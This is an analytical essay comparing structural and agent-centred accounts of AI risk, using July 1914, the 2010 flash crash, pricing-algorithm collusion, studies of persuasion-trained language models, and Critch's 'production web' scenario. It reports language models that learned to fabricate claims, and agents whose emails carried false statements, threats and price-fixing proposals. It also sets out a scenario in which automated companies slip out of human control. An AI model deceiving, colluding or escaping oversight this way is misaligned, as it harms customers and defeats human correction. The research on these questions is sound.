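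This is a special case of a broader theory that Dafoe calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which military and economic competition is only one of the pressures that decide which technologies last. Where that competition is weak, tastes, laws and local politics have more influence, as historians who stress social choice would expect. Dafoe therefore thinks that those historians and the technological determinists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they look. In St Petersburg on 29 July, the Tsar changed his mind within hours, but between 1860 and 1900 Europe's armies became more alike. The strength of the competition also matters. Britain, protected by the sea and its navy, did without conscription until 1916.

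One weakness of the argument is that any survivor is easy to explain as the fittest after the event, so the theory needs a way to identify in advance which technologies give an advantage. *Myths of military revolution* also disputes an apparently clear case of selection by force, European conquest overseas, because the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that supposedly made European armies superior. In *War and Technology*, Roland (2009) instead says that technology opens doors and people decide whether to walk through. Roland's example is the war chariot, which states around the eastern Mediterranean had to adopt or stop competing, until it lost its dominance within about a century of its largest battle. This example does little to weaken Dafoe's argument if, as one explanation holds, infantry with iron weapons defeated the chariots, because competition would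 then have both spread and removed them.

### Japan's firearms

A society that refused a powerful weapon and survived would be a better test, and the usual example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family took control in 1603, its government restricted gun-making, and Japan had more than two centuries of peace. The American writer Noel Perrin made the story famous in 1979, presenting it as proof that people can give up a military technology.

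The story that Japan gave up guns is partly a myth. The government and the regional lords kept stocks of them, and villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. It is more accurate to say that Japan "contained" firearms, a term from a theory that Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) summarises. According to the theory, deadly weapons can support peace where people have a lot to gain from investing in their livelihoods, but deepen violence where they don't. It contrasts Japan with West Africa, where imported guns led to escalation.

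Dafoe's mechanism can explain both why the restraint lasted some 250 years and why it ended. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and limited contact with foreigners, so an outdated army put them at little risk. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. The case suggests that people can refuse a technology while competition is weak, and that a government can sometimes weaken competition. It is weaker evidence on whether rivals who already fear each other can do the same.

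### The tests applied to July 1914

Different leaders might well have avoided the war. In 1887 Moltke's uncle, who held the same post, recommended a preventive war against Russia, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, overruled him. The comparison is imperfect because by 1887 the generals increasingly doubted that they could win quickly. The head of Russia's mobilisation section later said that different army leaders could have kept the peace. But the pressure of events also affected who was in charge. The Russian prime minister Vladimir Kokovtsov, who had argued for caution, lost his post early in 1914. By the replacement test, the leaders' aims and judgement therefore mattered much more than the preferences of typists did.

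The result of the pressure test depends on what Germany wanted. Bethmann's late appeal and the British offer might have led to a settlement if there had been a few more weeks. But if the German leadership preferred war, as Copeland and Lieber believe, more time would only have postponed it. The plans seem to have made a settlement harder in the last days of July, but they don't explain why Germany waited until then to look for one.

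By the reversal test, the situation changed within a week. On the evening of 29 July, the Tsar could still withdraw a mobilisation order. Once German troops had invaded Belgium, no single government could stop the fighting on acceptable terms, and about nine million soldiers died before it ended. But some leaders did not want to stop the war. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept American mediation, because he expected to win.

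### Leaders who said they had no choice

Taylor's explanation has always appealed to people partly because, as Trachtenberg notes, it excuses the politicians. The politicians had seen this themselves. During the war, governments published collections of diplomatic documents to prove that the other side was to blame, and Keiger's *Thinking the Causes of World War I* describes how skilfully they selected and cut the texts. On 30 July 1914 Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that control was lost and the stone had started to roll, but in a private conversation in 1918, quoted in Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), he admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

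People who say they had no choice need not be lying. *What can international relations theory learn* (Lebow, 2014) finds that leaders tend to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. Even a sincere claim to have had no choice is therefore weak evidence, and this applies equally to AI companies that say they cannot slow down alone. It is more useful to look at what people do when they think a constraint has gone. For a few hours on 1 August, Wilhelm believed that he no longer had to fight France. He tried to call off the attack in the west but not the war with Russia.

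## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes, whereas governments in July 1914 had a few days to stop and think. Computer programs did much of the trading, and as far as anyone knows, every program did what its owner had set it up to do. No news explained the fall, and prices recovered most of it within half an hour. Traders called it the flash crash. Investigators have records of every trade in the market where it began, so they can follow the events almost second by second.

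### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about 55,000 dollars. A fund that fears its shares will fall can sell E-minis as insurance instead of selling the shares. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint staff report on the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings.

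CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalls in the statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, through an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute. Its instructions set no minimum price or duration for the sale.

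Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and try to end the day owning almost nothing. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time to profit from the difference in price. Their selling spread the fall from Chicago's futures market to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they soon had to sell what they had bought, often to each other. According to the regulators' report, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

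By 2:45:28 the outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, found that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). Trading resumed with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day, and the E-mini went on to gain more than 40 points.

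Individual shares took longer to settle. In *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same main title, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report that Accenture sold for 39.98 dollars at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and 39.51 dollars at 2:50. Apple briefly sold for almost 100,000 dollars. The extreme prices came from placeholder quotes, which dealers posted because they were required to quote some price and which they never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier prices.

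### How obedient programs produced a crash

Waddell & Reed's program followed trading volume because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, for example, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing those contracts back and forth, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived. The regulators' report describes this kind of feedback. Many other firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved strangely. This protects a single firm, but when many systems stopped at about the same time, their offers to buy disappeared too. People wrote these rules, whereas the pricing algorithms in the next section learn their own strategies.

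The sociologist Charles Perrow had described failures of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He defined a system as having interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when its steps follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

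A market that can lose 1 per cent in half a second is tightly coupled. One sign that it was also complex is a fault that Aldrich and colleagues found in the data feeds. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, started arriving late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues had data that timed every order to the millisecond, but they could not tell whether the delay had frightened traders into withdrawing or heavy trading had simply slowed the reports.

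In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the futures market and the stock market had broken down, which would have left a large seller in Chicago dependent only on buyers there.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any system looks complex after it has failed. Other researchers have pointed to organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous and complicated systems with few serious accidents. This kind of crash can also happen without computers. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) includes a case from October 1987, when people still traded these futures face to face. Large sell orders at the opening, which the press attributed to George Soros, drove the price down by 22 per cent, and it recovered within minutes.

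### The fund, the fast traders and Navinder Sarao

In a statement on the regulators' report, the exchange operator CME Group (2010) rejected the idea that one customer had caused the crash. It pointed out that the customer's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading, and less than 9 per cent of trading while the sale was under way. Nautilus adds that such firms may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulators' finding that no trader's E-mini position had changed by as much in a single day that year.

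Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how far a sale of this size should move the market, using a formula they had fitted to about 400,000 orders in individual shares. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61 per cent, but the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. They suggest that selling too quickly may explain the difference. The regulators' report supports this. Some months earlier, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in a sale of similar size, which it carried out partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May, selling the same number took about 20 minutes.

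Kirilenko and colleagues compared the second-by-second trading of high-frequency accounts on 6 May with the three days before, and found no significant change while prices were falling. Shortly before the pause, these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices dropped further. An earlier draft of their paper, from 2011, concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The two findings are compatible, because a way of trading that does little harm on a calm day can do a lot when buyers are scarce.

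The regulators' account drew partly on an early version of this research, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, so neither independently confirms the other. Aldrich and colleagues provide a better check. They examined orders, including those that never led to a trade, and built a simulation in which a large sale in an unsettled market could produce a similar crash.

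In 2015 the authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. According to CFTC (2015), the program kept four to six such orders near the market price but moved them away whenever they might have been accepted. It allegedly ran for over two hours before the crash and put close to 200 million dollars of selling pressure on the market. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted gains of at least 12.8 million dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He had already spent four months in jail, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than more time in jail because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times'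 *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's guilt does not settle what caused the crash. In an interview with UC Santa Cruz (2016), the economist Eric Aldrich called the spoofing allegations "100 percent correct" but said that spoofing was not the cause. Aldrich and colleagues found that large orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had almost no relationship with later price movements. The British judge in the extradition case also had doubts, observing that the crash happened on just one of the 400 days on which Sarao had allegedly spoofed the market (Fortune, 2016). The study leaves open the possibility that other programs were watching for distant orders like Sarao's and withdrew when they saw them, which nobody can now prove or rule out. Even if they did, Sarao could hardly have foreseen the crash.

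### Circuit breakers since 2010

Within weeks the SEC and the exchanges had agreed on a circuit breaker for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the pilot scheme, which stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC also banned the placeholder quotes. From 2013 the exchanges moved to a system that prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market now stops trading for 15 minutes once the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent in a day.

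These rules have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth, partly because dealers could not price a fund while trading in the shares it held was paused. In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days. Those halts gave investors time to think, but the pandemic was real news and prices kept falling for some time. Economists also worry that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which would make prices fall faster.

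In a 2012 study published by the CFA Institute, Ananth Madhavan expected the reforms to help but thought another flash crash could still happen from a different cause. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion by mistake. British regulators later found that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of the order, and that a program had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Sweden's main share index fell by almost 8 per cent and regained most of that within minutes. *When Prices Dislocate* (Menkveld, 2025) describes a project that uses confidential records of who traded to study such price jumps in European futures.

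### What would have changed the outcome

Replacing the 16 fast traders with similar firms would probably have made little difference, since they traded much as they had all week. Replacing Sarao with an honest trader would probably not have prevented the crash either. A more careful selling program at Waddell & Reed might well have prevented it, and this is a realistic replacement because the company had sold more carefully before. But its goal was the same both times, to protect the shares it held. The replacement test therefore counts against an explanation based on conflicting goals, but it does not show that the crash was inevitable.

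The five-second pause is close to an experiment for the pressure test. The same programs, with the same owners, traded with each other before and after it, and the E-mini stopped falling. But the labels on the late trade reports appeared at almost the same time, so the effect of the pause can't be cleanly isolated. Aldrich and colleagues accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. Still, it gave every firm a chance to return to the market without having to go first, which no firm could have arranged alone.

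The crash also did well on the reversal test, because exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. level, so someone whose shares sold automatically at half price could not have the sale reversed.

### How such a crash could become permanent

The recovery depended on someone having the power to stop the market and a reason to use it. The E-mini trades only in Chicago, so one exchange could halt all trading in it, and a five-second pause lost that exchange almost no business. Trading in shares was harder to stop because it was spread across many exchanges. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, orders went to other exchanges instead. If each exchange had feared that pausing would lose it customers for good, all of them might have stayed open. That is why the later circuit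 breakers apply to every American stock exchange at once.

Buyers also had to know that the prices were wrong. People could see without a computer that Accenture was worth more than a cent. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who trade on what they think a company is worth. If those investors came to rely on the same programs for their judgement, or left the market, a pause would still give people time to act, but they would have no independent price to return to. The freight company was in a similar position once its route planners had left.

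A lasting loss would also need consequences that nobody could reverse, such as closed factories or deaths. It would probably have to happen slowly too, because the safeguard in Chicago responded to a sudden drop, and no circuit breaker of this kind would react to a market that moved a little further each month from what its users wanted.

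## Pricing algorithms and language models trained to compete

The trading programs of 2010 followed rules that people wrote. Some pricing software now works out its own rules by trial and error, and economists worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high together without any agreement between their owners. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this by letting two programs run rival firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Each program's only objective was to earn as much profit as possible over time.

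### How two programs learned to keep prices high

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores and corrects them as it gains experience. Each program could charge one of 15 prices. It remembered only what the two firms had charged in the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations, and it kept a score for every price in every situation. The score estimated how much profit the price would bring, both immediately and in later rounds. After each round, the program corrected the score of the price it had just charged:

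new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

Suppose a price has a score of 100. The program charges it, earns a profit of 8, and reaches a situation in which the best price also scores 100. The part in brackets comes to 103, so the score rises to 100.45. If the price had started a price war, the program would have reached a situation with low scores, and the price's own score could have fallen despite the good profit. The program therefore learns to take its rival's reaction into account without any theory of how rivals behave.

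At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they relied more on the scores, but after half a million rounds they still chose at random about one time in seven.

Economists judge the result against two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, the firms' combined profit is as high as it can be. In this market the competitive price was 47 per cent above cost, and the monopoly markup was about twice as large. Depending on the settings, the programs' profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 85 per cent in the two-firm version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

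High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. The researchers therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and then both gradually raised their prices again, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Nobody had programmed this punishment, but the result is what economists call collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each expects to be punished for cutting them.

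Two further checks support this reading. A program that can't remember past prices can't punish a rival, and a program that gives little weight to future profit isn't deterred by punishment. In experiments with either kind of program, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

### Petrol stations and language models

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how the stations' profit margins changed. They could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose by about 9 per cent after adoption, but only at stations with a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent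 when both did.

Better demand forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station with no competitor. The rise also began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as expected if the programs had to learn. But the researchers never saw the software at work, so the evidence that it learned to collude is indirect.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, though they were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Real markets may be less favourable to collusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM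 Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion weakened when the agents differed from one another as much as they typically would in practice.

Critics of the Q-learning result say it depends on slow or faulty learning. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take years even if each round lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open question, but they point out that profits started to rise long before the learning was complete and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained programs with new opponents. The extra profit fell from 85 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit to about 20 per cent, but the programs regained most of the loss in less than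 a tenth of the original learning time.

The charge of faulty learning is more serious. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory, which can't collude, also restricted output and so raised prices. Abada and Lambin have argued that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too little, and Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found much more competitive prices when programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices. However, the programs of Calvano and colleagues ended up playing well. In about half of the runs, neither program could have done better against the other's strategy, and on average a program gave up only 0.2 per cent of its possible profit, so a cleverer rival that arrived late would have found little to exploit. But the experiment can't rule out that two cleverer programs starting from scratch would never have reached high prices.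 GPT-4 is faster, but it was also trained on a great deal of text about pricing, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that collusion can emerge from trial and error alone.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

In the pricing experiments, customers suffer because the firms stop competing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition can also do harm, by making a language model less honest when its training rewards it for winning over an audience. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name for systems that persist even though everyone in them hates the result.

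El and Zou trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers, voters or users, who gave their thoughts on the two versions and picked one. The instructions for every task required the model to stay faithful to the product description, the biography or the article.

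The researchers compared two ways of learning from the audience. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other version. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience had thought of the two versions, to teach it which parts of a pitch had worked as well as which pitch had won. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the output on 1,024 new items per task for misleading or harmful content.

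El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. They repeated these figures when they presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

The figures need some unpacking. The gains are percentage points above a tie, so "6.3 per cent" means that the trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 56.3 per cent of comparisons. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to rates that were mostly low to begin with. And only the social media pair comes from a single model trained in a single way. The 6.3 per cent in sales belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning, for example, but the 14.0 per cent belongs to Llama after text feedback.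 Matching each increase to its own gain gives a less tidy picture:

| What GPT-4o flagged | Model and training | Gain over a tie, in points | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
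| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales result is weak. An increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent means about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54 per cent both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other check. The increase for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to about 49, is much better supported because all three checks agreed closely. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. Misaligned behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

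"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any figure that the source did not contain. For example, an article about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, and a trained model wrote 80. This test would flag a correct figure taken from outside the source but miss an invented quotation. El and Zou also count populist language as misaligned, which is debatable because a candidate may want it.

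### Simulated and real audiences

The simulated audience was odd. Its members had short biographies, and the examples El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. Misleading pitches increased by 18 per cent on average and populist language by 19 per cent, but disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The type of harm that training produces seems to depend a good deal on the audience.

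El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's description 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This shows that the gain in appeal carries over to humans, at least for sales, but not that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular. Real customers can also return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone and leave an angry review, whereas the simulated shoppers chose once and never saw the product.

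A more basic problem is that the study had no comparison group that went through similar training without an audience, such as a model trained on one of its two versions, chosen by coin toss. Fine-tuning a small model on its own writing might make it less accurate regardless of who chose the text, so without such a group nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from trying to please people.

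### Later experiments

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several teams have studied closely related questions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies. It used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, with a small Qwen model acting as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. The prosecutor had no opponent and three turns to argue for conviction. It had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

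Before training, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial when facing a sceptical juror, one inclined to acquit. After 100 training steps, it invented more than six. It also became far more persuasive. The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the juror's probability of conviction by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. Once trained, the prosecutor used false information in almost every trial with a sceptical juror, compared with 73 per cent of trials with a neutral one.

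The prosecutor was not always knowingly lying. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, models further along in training accepted more of them, so training had also made the models worse at telling evidence from invention. This can't fully explain the misaligned tactics, because the researchers then taught models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, and those models used just as many of the tactics as before.

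Telling the prosecutor which tactics to avoid, or showing it examples of honest arguments, helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Subtracting points from the reward for each misaligned tactic worked better. For the smaller model, it cut the number of these tactics by 57 per cent, but persuasion then improved by only 27 per cent, compared with roughly 75 per cent under the original reward. *Evolving Deception* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt in order to win, similarly reports that agents drifted towards deception when only victory counted, and that honest agents could also win but needed more forceful rhetoric. A company with aggressive competitors may not want to accept these disadvantages of honesty.

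All these models were rewarded for winning during training. Li and colleagues instead studied 13 leading models that had received no special training for the task. The models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to be profitable, and neither allowed nor prohibited deceit. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks.

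About two thirds of the misaligned emails were false statements of fact, and the main analysis found no stated intention to deceive in the summaries of the models' reasoning for any of them. Many were claims about past payments that the model could have checked. Some of the false statements were probably careless rather than strategic. The odds of a misaligned email were about 1.6 times higher when the sender was short of stock, and higher by a similar amount when the other party had recently sent one. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, though there was little data on it.

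### Pressure that becomes part of the system

The pricing programs fit the structural account fairly well. Each did what its owner wanted, and customers paid more because of how the two programs responded to each other. The models trained on audiences are harder to classify. The pressure came from outside, as a reward for winning people over, but training turned it into a habit of the model. The habit also carried over to other tasks, as the models that Wei and colleagues had trained only as prosecutors invented more claims when they had to sell a house or give advice on nutrition. Such a model would still make things up if the company that bought it lost all its competitors.

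Whether this habit counts as a misaligned goal depends on what the seller wants. If the seller was serious about the instruction to stay truthful, the model is misaligned, because the seller would reject a pitch that invents a silicone case. A seller who only wants the sale may be happy with that pitch, and then the model serves the seller at the customer's expense. The reward in El and Zou's experiment did not depend on whether the model followed the instruction, so it trained the model to serve the second kind of seller.

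This makes the two accounts less like rivals. Defenders of the agent-centred account have always said that training can instil aims nobody intended, and competition is one reason people choose such training. Competition between AI developers could have a similar effect if it leads them to reward results they have no time to check. But inventing a death toll is very different from resisting shutdown. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to persuade would try to keep its permissions or avoid correction, and a rise in exaggerated advertising should not be treated as evidence that it would.

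### Which comparisons the researchers made

The pricing experiments offer the cleanest comparison for the replacement test. Prices stayed high when the firms had different costs or faced different demand, but fell when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future. The outcome therefore depended on the programs' capabilities and the weight they gave to the future, not on any hostility to customers. Among language models, the choice of model matters more. The share of misaligned emails in the vending-machine experiment ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across models, although some sent so few emails that the exact ranking means little. Nobody ran El and Zou's experiment with a model that would rather lose a sale than mislead a customer. The closest test is Wei and colleagues' use of reward penalties, which did change the outcome.

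The pressure test gives an unusual result for pricing. Removing the rival would not help customers, because a single firm would charge the monopoly price anyway. Prices stayed high because each program could see the other's price and react to it, and removing that ability brought prices down. For persuasion, El and Zou compared models before and after training but never removed the contest. Wei and colleagues did remove it, and fabrication still increased. A reward for persuasion is therefore enough without a rival, and competition matters because it gives companies a reason to use such a reward. Li and colleagues compared models running a business alone with the same models facing competitors. The comparison covered business results, such as average profit ($3,076 alone and $1,447 in competition) and the number of days a business survived, but not the models' honesty.

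*MemeEconomy* (2026) comes closest to testing pressure directly. It put the same ten models through normal and desperate economic conditions. All ten behaved worse under desperate conditions, and the measure of misalignment rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increase ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral-Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B, so both the pressure and the model made a difference.

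On the reversal test, a laboratory can undo all of this by loading the earlier version of the model. A company can do the same, but it would give up the extra sales, and by El and Zou's figures the honest version would lose slightly more than half of its contests with the trained one. Owners of colluding pricing programs have no reason to reverse anything, because they benefit from the high prices. Customers and regulators would want the collusion reversed, but competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and the programs make none. Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with a human sales manager.

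## The production web: a scenario of an economy that runs without people

The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high each made one kind of decision for their owners. In the 2021 article *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined what might happen if companies handed over all their other decisions too. He called the resulting economy the production web. The individual steps in his story aren't backed by data, so it matters which assumptions the ending depends on.

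### How people lose control in the story

The scenario begins with software that can study a company's accounts, working methods and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including directing staff and settling disputes. Companies in almost every industry buy it, and those that don't begin to fall behind. Some of the companies that buy it even use it to replace their chief executives.

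Highly automated companies can negotiate faster, and they start to trade mostly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything, eventually supply each other with everything they need. One company develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

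For a while people are better off, because goods are very cheap. But banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't help much either, because competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers, and nobody can show any. Even the directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

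Critch tells this story several times with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or fall behind. Some citizens call for a shutdown, but a government could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

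The fastest version of the scenario takes little more than a year. Organisations that consist entirely of software trade in a new digital currency, run anonymous news sites that leak useful secrets, and win people over by building up to 100,000 free houses a day. They also send armed drones to pressure heads of state into giving up their nuclear weapons. This version is a poor example of a structural failure, because the agent-centred account predicts that AI would make such threats.

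### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch varies the details because he thinks they make little difference. In every version, automation increases and human control shrinks, which he attributes to competitive pressure to produce. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and different people may be in front at different times. Changing the whole group's plan might be easier than keeping one person away from the restaurant. He similarly suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop the process, and could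 even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

A process that keeps returning to its course probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures, as a thermostat does for temperature. In the production web, competition corrects departures by eliminating whatever produces more slowly. A bank or builder that insists on human managers loses business to companies that don't. Critch argues that someone who has found the loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which jobs will go first. He advises against thinking of the process as an agent, and he doesn't consider all such processes harmful. For example, he supports a proposal to have regulators of AI compete to find better methods.

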